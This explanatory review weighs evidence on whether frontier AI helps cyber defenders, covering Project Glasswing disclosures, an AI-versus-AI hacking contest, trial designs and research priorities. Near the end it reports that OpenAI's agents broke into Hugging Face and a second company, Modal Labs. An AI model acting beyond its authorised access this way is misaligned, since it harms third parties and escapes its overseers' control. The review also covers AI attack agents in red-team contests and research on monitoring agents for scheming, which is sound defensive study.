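The first three are easy to mix up. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on these tests, only one of which was explicitly about defence. No test of finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws were being disclosed. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 262% higher than in an average month of 2025. By July, Epoch AI counted about 2,500, five times the highest monthly count before the model was announced.

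But defenders were also spending far more on searching for flaws, partly thanks to Anthropic's credits. If spending triples and the new model finds no more flaws per dollar than the old one, the number found can still triple. The rise in disclosures therefore can't show how much better the new model is.

Even before these models, harm had grown while many measures of defence improved. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) sorts existing statistics into those about attackers, software weaknesses and consequences. Many in the first two groups had improved. Companies took more than 400 days to notice an intruder in 2011 and about a dozen by 2025. The share of scanned applications without any of the most common serious web flaws rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. But companies were reporting about six and a half times as many incidents as in 2008, and the median loss was 15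 times higher.

For some of these statistics, it is not obvious whether a rise is good or bad. Google counted 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public.) The rise could mean that attackers were doing well, or that companies were patching old flaws so quickly that attackers had to find new ones.

### What changed after Project Glasswing

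The most careful study of early access, by Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, compares 13 large US firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could have joined. The data include all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. The main comparison covers the six months on either side of the April launch.

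If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the firms with access is the effect of access. Disclosures by the 13 firms with access rose from an average of 29.2 a month each to 115.5, or 3.96 times as many. The Chinese firms' combined disclosures rose from 157.2 a month to 192.7, or 1.23 times as many. Dividing 3.96 by 1.23 suggests that access multiplied disclosures by about 3.2. Mosk's main estimate is lower, at 2.2, mostly because it gives every firm equal weight, so the very large increases at Google and Microsoft count for less.

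Several checks support a real increase. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before access, and repeating the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier showed no effect. The number of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times as many. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as those that a crash or a crafted input can reveal, which is better than expected given how hard they are to confirm. The firms also don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22.

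Mythos Preview's share of the increase is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the barred countries could use, came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. But the launch partners were already trying Mythos Preview in March, so the two models' effects overlap. A version of the analysis that gives large firms more weight attributes nearly all of the increase to Mythos Preview. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms outside China. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms may have gained access afterwards.

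Discoveries credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which accounts for roughly a third of the total rise. Another quarter came from individuals credited without an employer, who should not have had access to the model. They may have used public AI tools, or searched these firms' products more because they were getting more attention. The comparison with Chinese products removes this effect only if outsiders became equally interested in those products.

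Finding more flaws didn't slow down the repairs that Mosk could observe. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when a fix comes out. On this measure, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors also shipped fixes as quickly as before, a median of one day after publication. But these figures include only flaws that have been made public. The estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. There could therefore be a large backlog of unpublished flaws.

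Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. Software makers reward many of them for each valid report, and they now had to compete with the firms' own AI searches. A researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. If the shift is real, firms without access also benefited, because experienced researchers spent more time on their software. But some of the decline may have started before the launch, and it is small in absolute terms, at only about one fewer flaw every two years even for researchers who had concentrated on the 13 firms.

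### Fewer attacks, or only more flaws?

These results all measure output. To get closer to measuring harm, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the other by VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

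This sounds like a large reduction in attacks, but a share can fall because the total grew. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After: fewer attacks | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| After: same number of attacks | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% |
| After: more attacks | 3,000 | 21 | 0.7% |

The real figures look most like the third row. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, while their total disclosures rose by at least two-thirds. Mosk concludes that the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited "reflects dilution", and calls even that fall "suggestive rather than established". It is statistically significant over one month but not three compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one compared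 with large firms elsewhere.

The same thing happened across the software industry. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Disclosures rose by 45%, so the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws fell to 1.4% even though attackers were using more flaws. The median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted twice as many serious disclosures in the second quarter as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40.

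A fall in zero-days would be the best sign that attacks were prevented, because attackers should have fewer secret flaws left if defenders are finding them first. The share of the 13 firms' flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to large firms elsewhere, but it would have fallen even if attackers had used exactly as many zero-days as before. Defenders often learn of a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code has usually not been used in one. Adding hundreds of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the share that are zero-days.

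The number of zero-days did not change significantly, but the margin of error on Mosk's estimate runs from a fall of about 73% to a rise of about 84%. The 13 firms have only about four zero-days a month, so a moderate improvement is very hard to detect. If early access cut this to three, researchers would need about two and a half years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if they knew the old rate exactly. Before the launch, attackers had also already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit should appear later.

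Mosk writes in the abstract that frontier AI "helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This is true in that defenders fixed many flaws that nobody seems to have attacked, but it doesn't follow that anyone would have attacked them. In the body of the paper, Mosk makes this distinction clear and treats prevention as something the data have not yet shown.

Although more flaws were disclosed, attackers didn't exploit more of them. An industry scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures when compared with large firms outside China. Mosk thinks attackers may have limited capacity and choose only the most profitable flaws. If so, removing a thousand flaws that they would have passed over prevents few attacks today. It could prevent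 many more once AI lets attackers use flaws they currently have no time for, so the benefit of a head start may depend on future attacks.

### What the study can't show

Anthropic picked some of the largest software makers in the world rather than choosing firms at random. These firms have big security teams and might have increased their searches for flaws anyway. The Chinese firms are mostly much smaller and work under different rules, including a duty to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that these rules or their enforcement changed around the launch, but flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database would leave no trace.

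The comparison with Chinese firms is weakest for attacks. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers have used it is 175 days for Chinese firms' products and zero days for those of the 13 US firms. During the main comparison period, only eight flaws in Chinese products had known attacks within three months. The second comparison group, large firms outside China, is more suitable for studying attacks, but its data end in May.

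Undisclosed flaws are missing for every firm, whether it quietly fixed them or left them open.

The study also stops when the software maker releases a fix, so it doesn't show whether anyone installed it. Drawing on Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the security company Tenable reports that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to use.

Finally, even the number of exploited flaws doesn't measure harm, because an attacker might use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. A flaw like the one used against Equifax would count only once in Mosk's data, even though that breach affected millions of people.

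### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

An experiment avoids some of these problems because researchers can watch both the attack and the defence. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into computers. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. The defender could log in with full control, while the attacker started with only the machine's address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.

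The table shows how many of the 46 teams succeeded under different definitions of success.

| What the team had to do | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: get into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: fix at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fix a flaw and keep all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: do both and keep the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders did clearly better than the attackers when fixing one flaw counted as success. Once they also had to keep services running, their success rate fell by more than half and their advantage disappeared. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something. The automatic responders in the Swedish trial caused similar disruption.

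The evidence from Balassone and colleagues is too limited to challenge the view that AI currently favours attackers, although they see it as doing so. Under the strictest definition, attackers did better by 13 percentage points, with a plausible range from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. Finding no significant difference in 46 attempts doesn't show that the two sides were equal.

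The definitions also compare different kinds of achievement. A defender who fixes one of three flaws has succeeded under the first definition even if the attacker gets in through another. Under the strictest definition, a defender can succeed because the opposing agent was incompetent. People had to step in to redirect some agents, and 15 minutes was often too short to finish an attack. Hack The Box closed these contests in June 2025, so nobody can repeat them there with current models.

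A future contest could score attackers and defenders on one quantity, such as the number of minutes a machine was working and free of intruders. Attackers would try to lower it and defenders to raise it, and a defender would gain nothing by shutting down the service. Researchers could then run the same attacker against a machine with an AI defender, one with a human defender and one with none. This would show how much each defender improved the score, which comparing attackers' and defenders' success rates can't show.

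### What better evidence would need

AI companies could learn much more from their access programmes by choosing at random who gets access first. Suppose 300 hospitals qualify for a new tool but the company can support only 150 at first. It could draw lots, give the others access three months later, and compare the two groups in the meantime. A lottery seems fair when some hospitals have to wait anyway. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it chose the new members itself and didn't publish their names, so outsiders can't study what happened to them.

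A trial of this size could detect a change in how quickly hospitals install patches, but not in how often they suffer serious break-ins. If 10% of hospitals suffer a serious break-in each year, about 2.5% will have one in three months. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1,850 hospitals in each group. But if the tool raised the share of hospitals that install an urgent patch within two weeks from 30% to 50%, about 90 in each group would be enough to detect the change. A sensible trial would therefore use patching as its main outcome and also record break-ins, so that researchers could later combine the results of many trials.

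Choosing at random which organisations get a tool first works best when the tool protects only its user, as a system that investigates alerts does. This method would miss much of the benefit of a tool that finds flaws in Firefox, because hospitals still waiting for the tool would receive the same Firefox updates. For shared software, researchers could instead choose at random which programs to search first, then compare later attacks on those programs with attacks on the rest.

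Attackers may also move from protected organisations to unprotected ones. If 20 attacks shift from hospitals with the tool to hospitals without it, the tool will appear very effective even though just as many hospitals were attacked. Researchers can check for this by running the trial in some regions and not in others, then comparing the total number of attacks in the two sets of regions.

### Incident reports

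Trials need reliable information about attacks, and nobody collects all of it. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws that became known as exploited in the first half of 2026. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's official list of exploited flaws, according to Garrity. Healey and Jain couldn't find solid figures for deaths caused by cyberattacks. They want security companies to publish comparable statistics every year, and suggest that the US government report how often it declares a "significant cyber incident".

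A useful incident report would record how the attacker got in, whether a patch existed and for how long, whether the victim had installed it, which defences were running, and how much money or working time the victim lost. Reports should also cover failed attacks, because otherwise successful defences leave no record. To calculate how common break-ins are, researchers also need to know how many organisations would have reported one if it had happened, since ten break-ins among 100 organisations is a rate 100 times higher than ten among 10,000.

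New reporting rules usually make recorded incidents rise, whether or not attacks do. Suppose 1,000 attacks happen each year and victims report 20% of them. If a new law raises reporting to 60% while better defences cut attacks to 700, the official count will rise from 200 to 420. Governments should therefore start collecting reports well before they introduce a defence they want to evaluate. The count needn't be complete, as long as the missing share stays about the same. An article in Lawfare compares this to inflation, where a central bank can act on a clear rise without knowing the exact rate.

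Evaluators should also separate results by size of organisation. Healey and Jain cite figures showing that since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely to have one. A single average would hide this difference, and would be especially misleading for AI tools that reach large firms first.

### Patches installed and losses avoided

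Researchers can measure how widely some patches have been installed without anyone's cooperation, by scanning public servers and counting how many still run the faulty version. The most informative measure is the total number of days that all the machines stay exposed, counted in machine-days. Suppose that 9,000 servers install a patch after 5 days and 1,000 take 100 days. The total is 145,000 machine-days, and the slow group accounts for more than two-thirds of it. Getting the fast group down to one day would save 36,000 machine-days, while getting the slow group down to 30 days would save 70,000, but only the first change would improve the median installation time. Scanning misses machines inside private networks, so organisations would have to report on those themselves.

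Avoided losses are harder to measure because nobody observes the attack that would have happened. Insurers are in a good position to estimate them, since they know how many clients they cover as well as how many make a claim. They could compare claims from clients with and without a particular tool, though careful companies are more likely to adopt new tools and would probably have had fewer claims anyway. A few huge losses can also dominate the total. One figure isn't enough to judge whether harm fell. In 2024, ransomware attackers' income fell by 35%, largely because fewer victims paid, while the number of victims stayed near its record.

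The best measure of harm depends on the kind of misuse. Banks can count the money that customers lose to scams, including losses after a customer ignored a warning. For abusive images, repeated surveys would find victims who never contact a platform. For biological weapons, a count of zero attacks would not show whether the defences work, so researchers have to test individual steps by placing test orders with DNA suppliers or running laboratory trials with novices.

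AI companies could collect much of this evidence by requiring members to report their incidents and patching times as a condition of access. Members might hide a break-in for fear of losing access, so the reports should go to an independent body that gives the company only combined figures.

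## Choosing which research to do

Better records of harm would help people decide which research to fund, but they have to decide before those records exist. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Research funders have the same problem, and several groups have published agendas and expert surveys that could help them.

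### Two agendas

The broadest agenda is the Singapore Consensus. Its organisers collected research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other agendas, sent a draft to the participants of a May 2026 conference, and revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers from AI companies, universities and government institutes. The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from harms that were not prevented. The contributors added it because incidents of misuse and malfunction kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

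To defend against computer attacks, they want harder tests of what models can do, better predictions of how attackers will use them, and AI tools that favour defenders, especially tools for patching critical infrastructure faster. They also want ways to detect attacks by many AI agents working together. In biology, they want more uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with AI than with other tools, and agreement on how much uplift is unacceptable. They also want shared filters for training data, unlearning that survives retraining, and worldwide screening of DNA orders.

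For abusive images, they want shared filters, common standards, reliable ways to remove a model's ability to undress people, and measurements of how often children are harmed. For open-weight models, they want developers to test before release how dangerous a model becomes when someone deliberately retrains it to cause harm. They consider data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove at present. They also want tools that trace where a harmful model came from, and more resilience, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

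The contributors don't rank these projects, and they disagree about how to do so. A funder who can pay for only one therefore gets little help. The Singapore Consensus is more useful for finding work that rivals can share without giving up much. Competing aircraft makers pool safety information, for example, and AI companies could do the same with incident reports.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues more specifically for speeding up particular AI applications. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking tools, would help people see problems coming. Others, such as tools for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties, would help people cooperate. A third group targets specific dangers, for example by improving information security or detecting new pathogens. Forethought is mainly concerned with threats to humanity's survival, but much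 of its reasoning also applies to ordinary misuse.

Companies will eventually build most useful applications anyway, so nobody is likely to speed one up by decades. But a few months can matter if they determine whether a danger or the protection against it arrives first. Suppose a new kind of attack will become widely available in 12 months, and a defence against it will be ready in 14. Speeding up the defence by three months removes the two-month gap. If the defence were due in 30 months, the same speed-up would only shorten the gap from 18 months to 15.

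Forethought suggests four ways to speed up an application. Researchers can collect data for the task and write tests that score how well a model does it. They can build scaffolding, software around a model that helps it do a particular job. They can persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to the application. They can also remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or customers' lack of trust. One group can do most of this without others' agreement, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires consensus.

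Forethought thinks about 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such applications, but it doesn't show how it calculated this figure. It also warns that some tools for cooperation could help a small group take power, or help people extort others with believable threats. Its most practical advice for researchers is to ask what the next generation of AI will easily do anyway. By that test, developing a clever prompt for today's model is a poor use of time, while several years of records on how hospitals install patches will probably stay useful.

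### What experts rank highest

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to score 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They scored the areas they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. "Importance" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. "Tractability" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's overall score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. The table shows the top five areas and two that respondents considered important but hard.

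| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | People who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
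| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 6–7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Respondents clearly preferred testing and monitoring to theory. They rated security engineering as important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much, so a government may be better placed to fund it than a small foundation.

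The exact order means little because so few people scored each area. If one of the three people who scored the importance of weapons testing had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen from second place to fourteenth. O'Brien and colleagues also left out policy research and most measures far from the model, including DNA screening, faster patching in hospitals and cleaner air, so the ranking doesn't compare weapons testing with any of these.

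Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, interviewed senior experts and then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Seven more experts judged how hard each project would be. The paper lists the top ten projects for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which compares a project's importance with the effort it needs and how much others are already doing.

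A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, and a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two projects made both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Most of the projects protect AI systems from attack, so they address misuse only indirectly. An exception is research on AI that writes more secure code, which ranked fifth for importance.

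Three of the twelve researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The high ranking of incident sharing is easier to trust, because the contributors to the Singapore Consensus also want incidents to be shared.

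*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about harms instead of research. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They rated weapons and cyberattacks, a single category, among the five most severe risks. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

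These percentages are better for comparing risks than for predicting disasters. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years without new precautions. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The categories overlap, so the experts may not have believed this, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects cyberattacks to be "a permanent fixture", which is a reason to prefer defences that people can maintain for decades.

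### Do researchers neglect defence?

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 papers mainly about attacks and 518 mainly about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang could also calculate a ratio for 15 of another 21 surveys, and in those 15, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.15 to 1 on average.

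The first ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. If we count a paper each time a review cites it, the ratio is 1.40. Leaving out one review of attacks lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out one review of a defensive technique raises it to 1.92. The reviews also cover attacks on AI systems, such as fooling an image classifier or extracting private training data. They contain almost no information about whether researchers neglect patching, DNA screening or scam prevention.

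Zhang's explanation for the imbalance applies beyond the papers counted. A researcher can publish an attack that works once, on one model, under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models much less useful. Attack papers outnumber defence papers by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences but by only 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences, which suggests that publishing habits may contribute to the imbalance.

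Attack research could still deserve the larger share, because defenders have to know how systems fail. Zhang finds this argument less convincing for kinds of attack that researchers have studied for years. Another objection is that useful defences already exist but are hard to deploy. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, and wants more support for engineering and maintenance as well as for defence papers. Companies may also keep their defences private, so defence may be less scarce than it looks from published work.

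### Comparing the options

These sources suggest six criteria for choosing between projects. The first two are how severe the harm is and how much AI adds to it. The other four are whether the defence helps defenders more than attackers, whether companies will pay for it anyway, how long it will take to reach the people who need it, and whether researchers can measure if it worked.

The first table applies the two criteria about harm.

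| Harm | Severity | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Computer break-ins | The Equifax breach exposed records on about 148 million people | GPT-6.2 Astra took over an unwatched test network for about $168 a run |
| Biological weapons | A pandemic could kill millions, but nobody has documented an attack that used AI | No significant gain for novices in a 2025 laboratory trial, but about four times the accuracy on computer tasks |
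| Scams | Executives have sent fraudsters millions | Cloned voices and fake video; volunteers recognised only 52.6% of fake clips |
| Abusive images | In a ten-country survey, 2.2% of people said someone had made intimate images of them without consent | Pupils can make such images of classmates with "nudify" apps |

The second table applies the other four criteria.

| Defence | Who gains | Will companies pay? | Time to wide use | Measure of success |
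|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Both sides, so it matters who searches first | Yes; Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits | Short; partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month | Planted flaws found and false positives |
| Fixing flaws and installing patches | Mostly defenders | Partly; OpenAI promised $1 billion in support, but many maintainers lack time | Long; 471 days on average in hospital systems | Days that machines stay exposed |
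| Responding to intrusions automatically | Defenders, unless attackers take over the system | Security companies already develop it | Uncertain; most automated defenders in the Swedish trial were worse than none | Damage and disruption in staged attacks |
| Safeguards on hosted models | Defenders, though false positives also hinder them | Yes; AI companies already run them | Short, but open-weight models catch up in 3 to 12 months | Harmful requests missed at each rate of false positives |
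| Safeguards in open-weight models | Defenders, at some cost to useful research | Uncertain; only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards | Long; filtering means training a new model | Retraining needed to restore the dangerous ability |
| Screening DNA orders | Defenders | Not reliably; suppliers that don't screen save the cost | US rules take full effect in October 2027 | Dangerous test orders stopped |
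| Pathogen monitoring and cleaner air | Defenders | Probably too little, since most of the benefit goes to the public | Years | Extra days of warning, infections prevented |
| Checking payments and callers | Defenders | Yes, where banks bear the loss | Short; some banks and phones already do it | Money that customers lose |
| Blocking and removing abusive images | Victims | US law requires platforms to remove them; makers of "nudify" apps resist safeguards | Already in use, with large gaps | Repeated surveys of victims |

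The tables contain no scores because scores would hide too much. On a scale from 1 to 5, a pandemic can score at most five times as high as a trivial harm, although it could be millions of times worse. Adding scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for a fatal weakness on another. For example, a project that helps attackers as much as defenders could gain points for quick adoption even though it may do no good.

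Outside funding is best spent on defences that clearly help defenders more than attackers but that companies won't fully pay for. Fixing flaws outside the big technology companies and screening DNA orders both qualify, and researchers can measure progress on them within a year or two. Safeguards in open-weight models are a riskier investment but could prevent very severe harm. Safeguards on hosted models also matter, but AI companies have their own reasons to pay for them, so outsiders may contribute more by testing them than by building them.

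Incident reporting supports every other defence, so it isn't in the table. It suits public funding because a company that reports a break-in risks its reputation while everyone else benefits.

### Finding more flaws or fixing more

A funder might have to choose between paying for more searches for software flaws and paying for more people and tools to fix them. Anthropic's programme has produced far more findings than fixes, and some maintainers have asked for reports to come more slowly.

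Searching for more flaws may not help when projects can't fix the ones already reported. If a group of projects receives 300 confirmed flaws a month and can fix 100, doubling the number of reports still leads to 100 fixes, and people have more reports to read. Doubling the repair capacity would raise the number of fixes to 200.

Searching for more flaws is worthwhile where developers fix the ones that are found, as Mozilla does with Firefox. A funder should therefore check a project's backlog of unfixed flaws first, and pay for searching only where it is short. Searching can still help an overloaded project if it finds a flaw much worse than those in the backlog.

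Better ranking could be cheaper than either. Suppose a team can fix 100 of 1,000 flaws, and attackers will eventually use 14 of the 1,000 (in line with Garrity's figures). If the team picks at random, it will fix 1.4 of the 14 on average. If a forecasting tool places half of the 14 in its top 100, the team can fix seven, which would take about 500 fixes at random. This is a practical use for the forecasting tools that Forethought recommends, though attackers might respond by choosing flaws that the tool ranks low.

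Installing patches faster may matter even more than producing them faster. Suppose a patch is ready today, attackers will have an AI model that can exploit the flaw eight months (about 240 days) from now, and a hospital takes the average 471 days to install the patch. The hospital would be exposed for about 231 days. Finding the flaw and releasing the patch a month sooner would reduce this to about 200 days. Halving the installation time instead would put the patch in place just before the attackers had the model.

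On this evidence, additional outside money should usually go to repairs and installation. That recommendation would change if maintainers cleared their backlogs or if AI companies stopped paying for searches.

### Four views about what comes first

Some people want to put prevention first because certain harms can't be undone. Nobody can reverse a pandemic's deaths, and removing an abusive image doesn't make classmates forget it. Prevention can also take little effort when one company controls access to the dangerous ability. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey lean toward prevention, since tests of dangerous abilities mainly help developers decide what to restrict. But restricting a model helps least when anyone can download an equally capable one.

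Others put resilience first. Patched computers and good hospitals help whether or not an attacker used AI, and nobody has to predict the attack. The Singapore Consensus calls for more of this work, but as an addition to prevention. Resilience work is often slow and expensive, and it helps victims of abusive images much less than victims of a computer break-in.

A third view is that wider use of existing measures should come before new research. The Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but doesn't give a number. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The case for this view is strongest for patching, calling people back and matching known abusive images.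 It is weaker where AI is making an old defence obsolete, as it nearly did with DNA screening software before researchers repaired it. Adoption is also a subject for research, because nobody knows the cheapest way to get a small hospital to install patches on time.

The fourth view is that none of this will be enough unless AI development slows down. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, notes that it asks for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories want time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, and they argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing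 down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden.

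Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a more detailed proposal. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as wise but very slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

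Ninety days is less than a fifth of the time an average hospital system takes to install a patch, so research that speeds up installation would make any future delay more valuable.

It also matters who slows down. Suppose a leading company would normally be eight months ahead of open-weight developers. If only that company waits three months before building its next model, its vetted defenders get a head start of only five months. If everyone waits, the head start stays at eight months, and defenders get three extra months to prepare with the tools they already have. This is a good reason for the letter to emphasize international coordination. Open-weight developers might slow down somewhat anyway if they depend on copying stronger models.

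Researchers who favour slowing down can work on ways to verify an agreement, such as hardware that proves how a company used its chips without revealing its secrets. The Singapore Consensus includes such hardware among its priorities. Researchers can develop it before anyone decides whether a slowdown is wise.

### Skills and data

Fixing flaws requires engineers who know the software and can tell whether a patch will break something else. Getting patches installed requires people who have run computers in a hospital or water utility, and realistic copies of those systems for testing. Researchers need the dates when each flaw was reported and when its patch was written, released and installed, because a delay at one step can look like a delay at another. To forecast which flaws attackers will use, statisticians need records from decoy machines as well as official lists, which miss many attacks.

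Research on DNA screening needs molecular biologists, software engineers, and people who understand how laboratories buy their supplies. They need access to dangerous sequences to test the software, and records of past orders to test customer checks. Research on safeguards in open-weight models needs machine-learning engineers, biologists who can judge what to filter, and enough computing power to train the same large model twice. A small group without that computing power could test whether other people's safeguards survive retraining.

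In research on scams, psychologists and bank staff may contribute more than another team building a deepfake detector. They need records of which payments customers abandoned, which they completed and which they later reported as fraud, and trials with people who aren't expecting a scam. Research on abusive images needs child-protection specialists, lawyers and survey researchers, who can measure the harm without collecting the images.

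Several of these projects don't require access to the strongest AI models. A statistician can scan public servers for missing patches, and an economist can study insurance claims. But researchers who test what the newest models can do depend on the companies that make them for access. One expert surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues wanted funders to help independent researchers and university laboratories work with those models.
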